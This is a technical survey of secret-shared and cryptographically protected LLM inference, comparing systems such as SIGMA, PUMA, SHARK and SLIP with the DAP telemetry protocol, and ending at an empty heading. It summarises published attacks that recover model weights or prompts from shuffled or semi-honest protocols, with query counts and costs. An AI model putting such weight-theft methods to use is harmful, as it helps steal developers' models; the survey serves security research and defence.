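SIGMA works with numbers about 50 bits long, so a full table would have 2⁵⁰ rows, more than a quadrillion. Function secret sharing compresses such tables into short keys for certain simple functions. SIGMA also makes some tables smaller. GeLU, a common activation function, differs from a much simpler one only near zero, so a table of 256 entries covers the difference.

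The keys are short, but the hosts need many of them. On a 128-token input, the 13-billion-parameter model applies its activation function 70.8 million times. The version of SIGMA for ordinary processors uses 1.46 kilobytes of key each time, or about 100 gigabytes for the activations alone.

Even the matrix multiplications require some of this work. If the weight of 12 and the input of 5 are both in units of one sixteenth, their product of 60 is in units of 1/256. To get back to sixteenths, the hosts have to divide it by 16 and round down, which gives 3. If each host divides its own share, the result can be wrong. Shares of 34 and 26 give 2 and 1, which correctly add up to 3. But shares of 80 and 77, which also represent 60, give 5 and 4, which add up to 9 because dividing the shares separately ignores the wrap past 97. Some earlier systems used this shortcut with a modulus large enough to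 make errors rare, but later research showed that it is insecure. SIGMA uses a slower method that rounds correctly.

Das and colleagues report that cryptographic protection reverses which steps take the most time. Matrix multiplication dominates ordinary inference, while softmax, activations and normalisation dominate protected inference. This describes small models and older protocols well, but it fits SIGMA's larger runs less well. There, the three kinds of step took about 49% of the running time for BERT-base (110 million parameters) and only 21% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The rest went on multiplying matrices of long integers, rescaling the products, and moving key material into the graphics processors' memory. Even if all three kinds of step took no time, the Llama model would run little more than a quarter faster.

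Waiting for messages also takes time. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base on their own system, FuseFSS, and estimated 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a link with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their formula adds the time for computing, sending data and waiting, and these estimates imply about 1,100 rounds of messages, or 93 for each of the model's 12 layers. An 80-layer model with the same number per layer would need over 7,000 rounds. If a round trip between the hosts took 10 milliseconds, they would spend more than a minute per token waiting for each other.

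### How fast the systems run

PUMA (2023) was the first system in the audit by Das and colleagues to reach 7 billion parameters. It divides the computation among three servers, which reduces the work needed between multiplications because the protocol can rely on two of the three not colluding. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such protocols support at most four parties. The paper tests its own protocol, which supports more, on image networks instead of transformers.

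| System | Who sees the weights | Set-up | Model | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | None of the three servers, if the owner splits them | 20-gigabit network | LLaMA, 7 billion | 164 s |
| SIGMA (2024) | The provider, which is one of the two parties | One A6000 graphics processor each, 9.4-gigabit network | Llama 2, 13 billion, 128 tokens | 38 s, plus about 400 s for keys |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Both servers, by default | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor each | LLaMA, 7 billion, 64 tokens | 8.9 s, plus keys |

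The times can't be used to rank the systems because the models, inputs and hardware differ. PUMA's time covers all the work of generating one more token after the prompt has been processed, while SIGMA's is for a whole 128-token input. All three systems assume that the parties follow the protocol.

None of these measures two independent hosts running a model that neither can see. SIGMA's mathematics comes closest. Its provider knows the weights, but the computation uses them in masked form, so an outside owner could supply the masked weights to two hosts and the rest of the protocol would run the same way. SIGMA's times are therefore a fair guide to how long that arrangement would take.

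FuseFSS replaces SIGMA's handmade protocols for activations, softmax and rescaling with compiler-generated ones. On the same hardware, it runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on small models, and 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The gain may be smaller on large models because other steps take up more of the running time. For BERT-base, the steps that FuseFSS improves take 56% of SIGMA's running time and 42% of FuseFSS's. The 7-billion-parameter run in the table still used 134 gigabytes of keys, compared with 146 for SIGMA.

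SIGMA costs far more per token than the statistics systems cost per report. Its two parties and dealer together use about 116 seconds of graphics-processor time for one token from the 13-billion-parameter model. If a processor rents for $1 an hour, that is about 3 cents per token, or $32,000 per million tokens, excluding network costs. The Helper handles a million reports for about $5.

### An audit of 62 systems

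Das and colleagues tried to measure the whole field's progress but found that they could hardly do so from the published results. They recorded each system's assumptions and compared all 1,891 pairs of systems. They counted a pair as directly comparable only if the two papers matched on eight points, including what is protected, who is trusted, how closely the original model is reproduced, and which overheads are measured.

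Only one pair passed, NEXUS and Euston, because one paper had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. Even these two differ on whether the total time includes the user's own preparation. Of the other pairs, 1,798 conflicted on at least one point, and 92 lacked the information needed to decide. The most common conflict, found in 1,422 pairs, was over the parties and the threats they guard against.

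The audit also examined why each system was faster than the one it was compared with. Better cryptography contributed to the speedup in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only change. The faster system might also use a simplified model or newer hardware, or leave out preprocessing. Readers can therefore learn little about the protocol from a claim that one system is ten times as fast as another unless they know what else changed.

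SIGMA set the audit's record of 13 billion parameters in 2024, up from 0.34 billion in 2022 and 7 billion in 2023. When Das and colleagues finished collecting papers in July 2026, later systems had reached only 7 or 8 billion, not counting those that activate or encrypt only part of the model.

The audit estimated the resources larger models would need by fitting curves to each system's published measurements and extending the curves to 70 and 405 billion parameters.

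| System | What the time covers | 7–13 billion (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer, without preprocessing | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| PUMA | Three servers, all costs | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | Two parties without a dealer, all costs | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS | Computation on encrypted data, one query at a time | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

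All the times are for one token. NEXUS is much faster per token when it processes 32 queries at once, at a projected 7.6 minutes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, but a user can't always wait for 31 other queries to arrive. An ordinary server produces a token from a model of that size in tens of milliseconds, so the audit estimates that these systems are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower.

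SIGMA looks much faster than the other systems only if the time to send its keys is left out. The audit projects 1.4 terabytes of keys per query at 70 billion parameters and 4.9 terabytes at 405 billion. Sending the smaller amount would take about 20 minutes on SIGMA's own network, which brings the total time close to PUMA's. Messages during the run also limit speed. At 70 billion parameters, the systems that split the work between parties would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

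The projections extend well beyond the evidence, since 405 billion parameters is 31 times the size of the largest model anyone had measured. The curve for SIGMA passed a reasonable test, predicting the 13-billion-parameter model's running time to within 8% when fitted to the three smaller models. For systems with only one large measurement, the audit's projections depend on an assumption about how resource use grows with model size. Varying that assumption within a plausible range changes the results by a small multiple, which matters little when the gap is a thousandfold or more.

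The SIGMA figures may be too pessimistic in one respect, because they come from a run that processes 128 tokens to produce one. A service that kept the intermediate results in shares would have less work to do for each later token, just as ordinary services save time by storing earlier keys and values. It would still have to do the work that depends on the number of weights.

### Open weights change the problem

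*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, August 2026) describes a protocol that hides the user's prompt from two non-colluding servers but leaves the model's weights public. Kanav Gupta was also one of SIGMA's two lead authors. The new protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, and each server does no more work than ordinary inference would require. A user can run Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters using 179 megabytes of storage on their own device, instead of the 140 gigabytes the model would take up.

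The saving comes from giving the servers only the work that is easy to do on shares. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as one of several recent systems that outsource matrix multiplications. In such a system, the user's device splits a list of numbers between two servers, each server multiplies its share by the public weights, and the device adds the two results. The device then applies softmax, activations and normalisation to the combined result and splits the next list. The servers need no triples or function keys and send nothing to each other. Both servers still do the full multiplication, so the user pays for about twice the ordinary computing.

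Maverick, from September 2026, needs only one server. The device adds a random mask to its list, sends the sum, and subtracts the mask's effect from the answer. Computing that effect would normally take as much computation as the original multiplication. Maverick avoids this by building each mask from a few columns of a large public matrix and publishing a table of every column multiplied by the model's weights. The device looks up the results for the columns it used and combines them. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the side doing the masking takes 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, with masks prepared in advance. The two sides exchange messages for every multiplication, so the private version needs a very fast link, such as one inside a data centre.

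Both results are too recent to be in the audit. They exceed the audit's record of 13 billion parameters for hiding prompts, but they don't help an owner who wants to hide weights.

### How much of the cost comes from hiding the weights

The multiplications are not the main difficulty. With E fixed and the preprocessing done, a host with a share of the weights does as many matrix multiplications as a host with public weights, and for each one the hosts exchange a list of numbers the size of the input. If secret weights added only this exchange, a split model would be practical on a fast network.

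However, nobody can be allowed to see the results. If the owner let the user's device do the softmax and activation steps, as in the open-weight systems, the device would see the list X that goes into a weight matrix W and the list WX that comes out. With 10,000 inputs per token, about 10,000 sufficiently different tokens would give the user enough equations to solve for all of W, and the same tokens could reveal the other matrices too. Maverick's published table would reveal the weights even sooner, because it consists of known combinations of them.

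The hosts can't see these numbers either, for the same reason, even if users don't mind the hosts reading their prompts. A host that knows the prompt knows the input to the first matrix, so the output and everything computed from it have to stay in shares. Letting the hosts read prompts therefore saves them very little work. Keeping most of a model public and secret-sharing only a small adapter makes the multiplications less work, but the numbers passing through the private parts still need protection, and so do the softmax and activation steps that follow.

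Public weights alone do not make inference fast. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default and still takes seconds per token, because its servers do every step on shares. Inference is much faster if the servers leave the steps that are hard to do on shares to the user, who does them in the clear. An owner can allow this only if the weights are not secret.

On this reading, keeping the weights secret accounts for most of the extra work. SIGMA takes 73 times as long as ordinary inference on the 7-billion-parameter model, not counting preprocessing, whereas the servers in the August protocol do no extra work. The measured speed-up is smaller, at 11 to 14 times, presumably because the user's device and its connection also take time. This speed-up is the closest thing to a measure of how much hiding the weights slows inference, but it is a rough one because the two systems differ in other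 ways.

An owner could avoid much of this overhead by having one trusted machine do the steps between multiplications. Merbaum and colleagues compare Maverick with MOSAIC, which works this way and hides both the prompt and the model from the machines doing the multiplications. MOSAIC used one trusted graphics processor and three untrusted ones to run a 72-billion-parameter model, more than five times the size of the audit's record. The trusted processor spent 43 milliseconds on each token. Maverick, with public weights and one untrusted processor, was 10 to 12 times as fast, but its time excludes preparing the masks, which MOSAIC's includes. MOSAIC's trusted processor would probably be a hardware enclave, however, and an owner who trusts enclaves has less reason to split the weights between two hosts.

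## When a server or user breaks the rules

In a statistics system, a server or user that breaks the protocol's rules can spoil the result but should not be able to expose anyone's answer. Most systems that run models on secret shares have been shown to protect the secrets only when every party follows the protocol, so a party that doesn't may be able to recover the weights.

### What DAP guarantees

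DAP keeps answers private as long as one Aggregator is honest, even if the other cheats with help from the Collector and some of the devices. A correct total requires both to be honest. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, either Aggregator can change the total by any amount, whether by sending a wrong subtotal, leaving out reports or interfering with the check on a particular report. It can also prevent any total from being produced by refusing to answer. This weakness is tolerable when the operators want the statistic themselves, since Mozilla would gain little from falsifying its own page-loading times. If a total decided how much an advertiser had to pay, an operator with a stake in the payment would have a reason to cheat.

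Nobody can verify that millions of devices are all honest, so DAP assumes that some are malicious. Each device must prove that its answer is valid, which limits what a malicious device can do.

### Checking a report that neither server can read

Without a check, a user voting for a page layout could cast 50 votes by entering 50 instead of 1. The servers can prevent this by testing whether each user's list adds up to 1. In the earlier example, the first browser's list was 0, 0, 1, 0. The Leader's shares of it (12, 88, 45 and 7) add up to 55 modulo 97, and the Helper's (85, 9, 53 and 90) add up to 43. The servers exchange these two sums and add them to get 98, which is 1 modulo 97. They learn nothing else about the list, because every honest list gives the same result.

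A dishonest user could still submit 0, 0, 3, −2, which also adds up to 1. To catch this, the servers test whether x(x − 1) = 0 for every entry x, which is true only of 0 and 1. For both 3 and −2, the product is 6. The servers can test all the entries at once by multiplying each product by a random number and checking that the results add up to 0. With random numbers r and s, the dishonest list gives 6r + 6s, which is 0 modulo 97 only if s is −r. The chance of that is 1 in 97, but real systems use a much larger modulus, which makes it practically zero.

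The servers can't multiply shared numbers without help, so the browser does the multiplications and includes shares of the results in its proof. The servers use a secret verification key to spot-check those results in a way the browser can't predict. A device that learned the key could forge a proof for an invalid list. Someone who chose the key to target a particular report might also make the check leak part of the answer. The draft therefore advises fixing the key before any device creates a report.

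A valid answer can still be false. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a height survey that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. A malicious device can falsely report 250 cm. One false report hardly matters in a large batch, but an attacker may control many fake devices. If 900 real people average 170 cm and 100 fake devices all report 250 cm, the average rises to 178 cm, even though every report passes the check.

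A service can make fake devices harder to create by requiring each report to include a token from an identity system. Both Aggregators can then check the token independently. DAP doesn't require tokens because some apps have no logins and no obvious way to tell a real user from a fake one.

### Relying on good behaviour

Of the 62 private inference systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 assume that everyone is semi-honest and only 4 protect against malicious parties.

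The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) says that researchers typically make this assumption when the parties already partly trust each other. Its example of malicious behaviour is a party refusing to send data, which stops the computation but doesn't expose anyone's secrets. A party that sends altered data can do much more harm.

Companies also have reputations to protect, but this deters only those that expect to be caught cheating. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) describes ways for a participant to cheat, with little risk of detection, while several parties train a model together. Because the attacks target training, they don't carry over directly to a finished model, but the paper's objection to relying on reputation still applies.

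Reputation also doesn't restrain an intruder. An intelligence agency that has taken over a host's machines can replace the protocol software, and the other host will see only the messages that the new software sends. According to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026), the operating system, graphics driver and network software, which together handle all the data, are among the easiest parts of a server to subvert. An attacker who has spent millions of dollars to gain control of them has no reason to leave the software unchanged.

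Users are also a threat to a model. In DAP, each device supplies its own secret, so a cheating device can distort the total but has no long-lived secret to steal. A model's users, however, query a system that holds someone else's secret, the weights, which they may want to steal.

### What a cheating user achieved

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) shows how serious this threat can be by attacking a family of two-party protocols. In these protocols, the provider knows the weights, and the provider and the user's device each hold shares of the numbers passing between layers. Because the device takes part in every layer, a malicious user can interfere with the computation midway, whereas a customer of an ordinary service can only choose the input and see the answer.

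This extra access let a cheating user learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used answers alone. In a talk on the paper, the researchers add that their attack recovers the weights exactly, while the earlier one only approximated them. They tested it on networks 100 times deeper than those used for the earlier attack, with 60 times as many parameters. These were image networks, so the results don't show how many queries a language model would need.

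*SEEK* (2022) describes an attack that works even when the service returns only the name of a category, such as "dog". On ResNet-18, an image classifier, it recovered each parameter in fewer than 50 queries on average, with an average error below 0.03%. That network has about 11.7 million parameters, so recovering all of them this way would take up to 600 million queries.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues also built a defence called Muse, which tags each number the user's device holds so that the provider can detect changes. Suppose the device holds 12, and the provider has two secret numbers, 35 and 20. The tag is 35 × 12 + 20 = 440, which is 52 modulo 97. During preprocessing, the device receives the tag without learning the 35 or the 20. If it later sends 17 instead of 12, it also needs the matching tag, 35 × 17 + 20, which is 33 modulo 97. The device can't compute that, and a guess has a 1 in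 97 chance of being right. In a real system, the chance is negligible.

Muse also withholds the keys for the next activation step unless the device's numbers pass the check. It still assumes that the provider is semi-honest. Lehmkuhl and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a service has one provider but many users, who have varied motives and can easily stay anonymous.

Once preprocessing is done, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as an equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Its preprocessing takes about 2.2 times as long and sends about 20 times as much data. Muse is still 13 to 21 times as fast as general-purpose protocols that protect against malicious users. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) later presented a system meant to provide the same protection while being roughly as efficient as a semi-honest protocol.

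When an owner splits a model between two hosts, an ordinary user can't carry out the Muse attack, because the user's device only splits the query at the start and combines the answer at the end. The hosts, however, take part in every layer. A malicious host doesn't normally choose the queries or see the answers, but it could do both by opening a customer account, which would give it much the same access as the cheating user in Muse. Muse doesn't protect against this because it requires the provider's server to be trusted, and in a split service either host might be malicious.

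### What it takes to guard against both parties

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-party system designed to withstand cheating by either party. Like SIGMA, it uses function secret sharing and needs a trusted dealer, but its dealer supplies tagged material. If a check fails, the honest party stops. A malicious host can therefore shut the service down but shouldn't be able to learn the weights or pass off a wrong answer as correct.

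Xue and colleagues estimated the overhead by modelling a protocol of SHARK's type, not by measuring SHARK itself. For one query to BERT-base, the dealer must send 37.6 gigabytes instead of the 17.1 that a semi-honest protocol needs. The query takes 43.9 seconds instead of 18.8, and delivering the dealer's material takes 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds. The increase is similar for larger models. Semi-honest inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs 256 gigabytes per query, and the largest figure for the maliciously secure version is about 563 gigabytes.

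Newer designs have reduced this overhead. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) runs 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as SHARK and needs a third as much communication for BERT-base. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds up to 18.9 times those of earlier general-purpose frameworks. Its communication grows in proportion to the number of parties, whereas in the older frameworks it grows with the square of that number.

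A third server also helps. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses three servers and protects against malicious behaviour, yet once preprocessing is done it matches or beats several semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2. Such three-party protocols usually assume that at most one party cheats. The owner would have to find a third independent host, and any two of the three might be able to recover the model by colluding.

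Xue and colleagues propose a protected hardware module beside each server's graphics processor. The module acts as the dealer and checks everything the rest of the server computes, which avoids sending gigabytes of material. In their performance model, a BERT-base query takes 3.83 seconds, compared with 1.42 for a semi-honest version with similar hardware. But the modules have access to the inputs, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks on the modules. The owner therefore has to trust a chip, which they may have chosen secret sharing to avoid.

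On these figures, protection against cheating multiplies the running time by about two or three, which is small compared with the slowdown from private inference itself, a factor of a thousand or more over ordinary inference. An owner who can accept the slowdown of running a model on shares can probably accept the checks too. But the evidence comes mainly from models the size of BERT-base, and a factor of two is harder to accept when the dealer is already sending terabytes.

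Protecting against malicious servers adds very little overhead when the weights are public. The open-weight protocol by Gupta, Katz and Miers keeps prompts private even if both servers are malicious, provided they don't collude, and it adds no work for the servers. The user can also verify the answer with information that the model's owner publishes. DAP gives the Collector no comparable check, so the Collector has to trust both Aggregators for a correct total.

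### Small leaks add up

A flaw in a protocol might reveal one bit of the secret each time the servers run the protocol. For example, a cheating party could change a number and watch whether the computation fails. If failure depends on the secret, each attempt answers one yes-or-no question about it.

DAP's Aggregators count each report once and refuse repeats, so the attacker learns one bit about each report. That can be serious, since one bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no answer. But the attacker can't learn more from the same report later, and a software fix protects every report that devices send afterwards.

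A model's hosts use the same weights for every query. A trillion parameters of 8 bits each contain 8 trillion bits, so at one bit per query an attacker would need at least 8 trillion queries to collect them all. At one kilobyte (8,000 bits) per query, a billion would be enough. The table shows how long this would take if the service handled 100 million queries a day and every leak revealed something new.

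| Leak per query | Queries needed | Time at 100 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 8 trillion | 219 years |
| 1 byte | 1 trillion | 27 years |
| 1 kilobyte | 1 billion | 10 days |
| 1 megabyte | 1 million | 14 minutes |

A one-bit leak is therefore harmless within the one to two and a half years that a model usually stays in service, but a one-kilobyte leak could expose the whole model in under two weeks. A thief may not need every bit, because rounded weights also work.

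These times apply to a malicious host, which takes part in every customer's query. A malicious user can collect leaks only from their own queries. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has described peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate a billion queries would take about 11 months. Rate limits and account checks can slow a user down further, but they don't affect a host.

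Share refresh protects against a thief who has one host's old share and the other's new one, but not against a malicious host. A malicious host can keep its own share from every week, so anything it learns about the other host's share in a given week reveals something about the weights. Because the weights stay the same, the host can combine what it learns over the years.

Leaking even one bit per query is dangerous if the bits reveal a short secret that gives access to a much larger one. If one host kept the 32-byte seed it used to generate its shares, the other could collect the seed's 256 bits in 256 queries and then reconstruct the first host's half of the model.

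Protocols that tolerate malicious parties are designed to prevent such leaks. Xue and colleagues calculate that, over about four billion batches of checks, a cheat has less than a 1 in 2¹⁴⁷ chance of getting a false value past their tags. But their proof covers the protocol and not every property of the machines running it, and timing, message sizes and software errors can also reveal information. Das and colleagues found that some papers model these leaks formally, some exclude them and some don't mention them.

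### Shuffling numbers instead of hiding them

Letting the user's device do the softmax and activation steps saves a lot of work, but the numbers it receives can reveal the weights. Several designers have tried to prevent this by shuffling the numbers before the device receives them. An activation function works on each number separately, so their order doesn't affect the calculation, and the provider can restore the original order afterwards.

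This makes inference much faster. *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) produced a token from a 6-billion-parameter model in about 3 seconds over a connection with a 10-millisecond round trip. According to the paper, fully cryptographic systems take several minutes per token.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling gives a weaker guarantee than secret sharing, because the numbers themselves remain visible. They argue that shuffling is still secure in practice because there are too many possible orders to guess. A list of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders, and the lists inside a language model contain thousands of numbers.

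Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that an attacker doesn't have to guess the order. They recovered the weights of two small language models, using about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimated the cost at under $1 per model, based on ordinary commercial prices. A private service would charge more, but even at a hundred times the price, the attack would cost less than $100 per model.

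The recovered weights are in a shuffled order, but the order is consistent from one layer to the next, so the model works the same way. Li and colleagues measured the copies' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Perplexity of | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| The recovered copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| The copy after further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

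The further training took at most six minutes and brought both copies close to the originals. The comparison overstates how close they came if the training text resembled the test text.

Each query revealed about 1,700 of the roughly 85 million weights in GPT-2's layers, which puts the attack near the one-kilobyte row of the table above. The number of queries grows with the width of the widest layer, not with the total number of weights. At the same ratio, a model whose widest layer had 40,000 numbers would need about 640,000 queries. Li and colleagues report that accuracy falls as models get larger, and their two models are tiny, while PermLLM's own test model was more than 40 times the size of GPT-2. The estimate is therefore only a guide to how many queries the attack would need, and doesn't predict that it would succeed.

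The attacker in these experiments follows the protocol throughout, so the attack works within the semi-honest setting for which the shuffling schemes were designed. Tags like those in Muse and SHARK wouldn't prevent it, because the attacker doesn't need to alter anything.

Shuffling has also failed to protect prompts. *Hidden No More* (2025) describes an attack that recovers prompts almost perfectly from a model's internal numbers when the attacker knows the weights. The attack still works after shuffling and against some defences that add noise. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reports that it broke three published schemes, including PermLLM.

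STIP, another of the three, aims to hide a provider's weights from the company that runs the model, which is also the purpose of splitting them between hosts. It gives that company a shuffled copy. A consistently shuffled model works like the original, so to use a stolen copy, someone might only have to find out how to feed text in and read the answers.

*Hidden No More* proposes replacing shuffling with Cascade, in which several machines each process part of the prompt. Thomas and colleagues report that it runs up to 100 times as fast as cryptographic systems and resists the attacks they tried, if the user divides the prompt suitably. They acknowledge that it has no cryptographic guarantee. Cascade gives every machine the full weights, so it can't hide the model from them.

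## Who holds the shares and what keeps them apart

Tags and proofs can catch a server that sends false numbers, but they can't stop two operators from copying their shares onto the same disk. The shares stay apart only if the operators have good reasons not to pool them, and those reasons depend on who the operators are and who chose them.

### Who chooses the servers

A phone's user owns the answer that the phone splits, but can't be expected to keep a server online to hold half of it. The software maker picks the two servers, and the user either accepts them or doesn't report. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that an app could identify the Aggregators and let users decide whether to trust them, but few users would have any way to judge.

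The software maker also controls which encryption keys the phones accept. According to Geoghegan, phones in the COVID-19 system trusted the aggregation servers' keys because a certificate authority run by Apple had signed them. Whoever controlled that authority could have signed two keys of their own and received both halves of every report. But a company that writes a phone's operating system could also read the answer before the phone splits it, so users have to trust that company anyway.

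A model developer is in a much stronger position. It is a single organisation with lawyers and security staff, and it can inspect its hosts, write penalties into their contracts and replace them. It can also keep one of the shares itself.

### The owner as one of the parties

Suppose the owner keeps the share 50 and gives a host the share 59. The host can't rebuild the weight by conspiring with anyone else, because the other share never leaves the owner. With two hosts, the owner can split each weight into three shares and keep one. Because the owner has to take part in every query, it can shut the service down at any time by disconnecting, but an outage on its side also stops the service.

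The owner also needs as much hardware as a host. In SIGMA, the two-party system by Gupta and colleagues, both parties evaluate a key for every step. Given SIGMA's slowdown on the 7-billion-parameter model, an owner with enough processors to do its half could serve about 60 times as many queries by running the model alone.

DAP can run with one strong server and one weak one. In the draft, the Leader is expected to have no limits on storage or computation, but the Helper can be "modestly provisioned". The Leader does most of the storing and organising. Both do similar arithmetic on each report, but so little that a small machine can keep up. In split inference, arithmetic is most of the work and the parties wait for each other at every step, so the slower one limits the speed of the whole computation.

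The owner could act as the dealer instead, preparing random material for two hosts before the queries arrive. The hosts can answer only as many queries as they have material for, so the owner can limit or end the service. But the two hosts still hold all the shares, so together they can rebuild the weights without the owner. Dealing also takes the owner far more work than answering the queries directly.

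### SLIP: keeping a small part of the model

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) is designed to leave the owner much less work. It divides selected weight matrices into a small part that has most of the effect, which the owner keeps, and a large remainder, which the host sees in the clear. These parts are not random shares. The host runs the other layers by itself.

The division uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called components, in order of strength. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a stronger component with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a weaker one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The owner keeps the stronger component and gives the host the weaker one. The owner and host process the input (2, 1) modulo 97 as follows.

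1. The owner adds a random mask, say (30, 50), and sends the host (32, 51).
2. The host multiplies this by its part of the matrix and returns (−19, 19).
3. The owner has already worked out what the host's part does to the mask, which is (−20, 20). It subtracts this and gets (1, −1).
4. The owner multiplies the original input by its own part, which gives (6, 6), and adds the two results to get (7, 5). This is what the full matrix would have given. The owner then applies the activation function.

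Jain and colleagues prove that the masked lists reveal nothing to the host. They also add a check for false answers. The owner multiplies each of the host's two numbers by a secret random number, adds the products, and compares the sum with a value it can compute from its own records with little computation. A false answer would pass once in 97 attempts with this small modulus, and almost never with a realistic one.

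#### Is the exposed part safe to give away?

Both papers assume a "safe" decomposition, meaning that the exposed part helps a thief no more than ordinary access to the finished model would. The small example above isn't safe. The host can see that its component points in the direction (1, −1), so it knows the missing one is at right angles to that, and only the missing component's strength is unknown. Refael and colleagues show that withholding one component is never enough, and they suggest withholding about 50 per matrix.

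In their experiments, removing fewer than ten components from some types of layer in a single block raised the model's perplexity from around 10 to thousands. They also tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by training it further on a public dataset, but it didn't recover when the host had between 92% and 97.5% of the work.

This test was easier to pass than the definition of safety requires, because the definition lets the thief query the real model and the attacker in the experiment learned only from public data. In the version of Llama 2 that Refael and colleagues use to estimate costs, the owner keeps about 29 million numbers out of 3.8 billion. A malicious host would have to learn only those missing numbers, less than 1% of the model, and could train on the real model's answers. A thief who broke into the owner's machine would need to copy only about 57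 megabytes, at two bytes per number, so limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent the theft.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on a related design that gives an untrusted processor disguised weights. The attack reconstructs the weights without querying the model, but it needs the public model from which the developer started, so it would not work against a frontier developer that trained its model from scratch.

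#### What SLIP would cost

Refael and colleagues simulated the owner's workload and the running time instead of measuring them. They split 70 of the model's 224 layers and estimated that the owner would do 1.5% of the operations and that a run would take 0.22 seconds.

The time looks far too low. It allows 71 milliseconds for sending data, which is about one round trip at the assumed network delay of 35 milliseconds each way. But the simulation treats the layers as a chain, so 70 split layers need 70 round trips, or 4.9 seconds. By the paper's formula, the parties also exchange about 74 megabytes, which takes another 3 seconds on the assumed connection and brings the total to about 8 seconds. Inside a single data centre, the network would add much less time.

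The owner's 1.5% also covers only the work of mixing 50 stored noise vectors, whereas working out the effect of a fresh mask takes a full multiplication by the host's matrix. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show why mixing a fixed set of vectors is dangerous. If the owner mixes ten vectors, the masks have only ten independent directions, whatever the mix. An attacker who can submit an input of all zeros sees the masks by themselves, learns those directions and filters them out of later messages.

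The researchers list SLIP among the systems that mask data in this general way, but they attacked other systems. Their attack recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. Computing fresh masks during the query prevented the attack but made the system 37 to 55 times slower. A model owner using SLIP could compute fresh masks in advance, which would avoid the delay but would not reduce the total computation. With 70 of 224 equal-sized layers split, the owner would do about a third of the computation needed to run the whole model alone.

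| Arrangement | Can the hosts rebuild the model by themselves? | Owner's work per query, compared with running the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two hosts make their own random material | Yes | None |
| Two hosts, owner as dealer | Yes | More than 50 times as much, in advance |
| Owner and one host | No | About 60 times as much, during the query |
| SLIP with fresh masks | No, if the decomposition is safe | About a third, mostly in advance |

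Of these, only SLIP gives the owner a useful saving while withholding part of the model from the hosts, but its secrecy, unlike that of the others, depends on an untested property of the weights.

### The price of both shares

If the hosts hold all the shares, the owner has to make collusion unprofitable. Let G be what a buyer would pay for both shares, and q the chance that the owner detects the sale and can prove it. If operator A would then lose F_A, it should refuse any bribe smaller than q × F_A, and the same goes for operator B. The buyer has to satisfy both, so the operators are deterred when

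q × (F_A + F_B) > G.

The table applies this to a week of 100 million reports and to a frontier model. All the dollar figures are assumptions.

| | Week of telemetry | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What a buyer would pay | $100,000 (0.1 cents per report) | $500 million |
| What each operator would lose | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Chance of detection needed | 0.5% | 12.5% |

Nobody would pay much more for a stolen model than the cost of training or distilling a similar one. But the penalty for selling it is also limited, because an operator can't lose more than it has. Two small hosting companies worth $200 million each could lose at most $400 million between them, so a $500 million bribe would be worth taking even if they were certain to be caught. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes this temptation through a fictional cloud provider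 that is struggling against bigger competitors and needs the buyer's money to pay its staff.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) argues that money and reputation give cloud providers good reason to follow the protocol. This argument is convincing for ISRG, which also runs Let's Encrypt and would lose far more than a telemetry contract if browser makers stopped trusting it. But operators who secretly pool their shares may face almost no risk of being caught.

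The calculation also treats each operator as a single decision-maker. An engineer who sells a copy of the shares for $5 million risks prison but doesn't have to cover the employer's $2 billion loss. If a government orders both operators to hand over their shares, they may face a penalty for refusing.

### Tracing a leaked share

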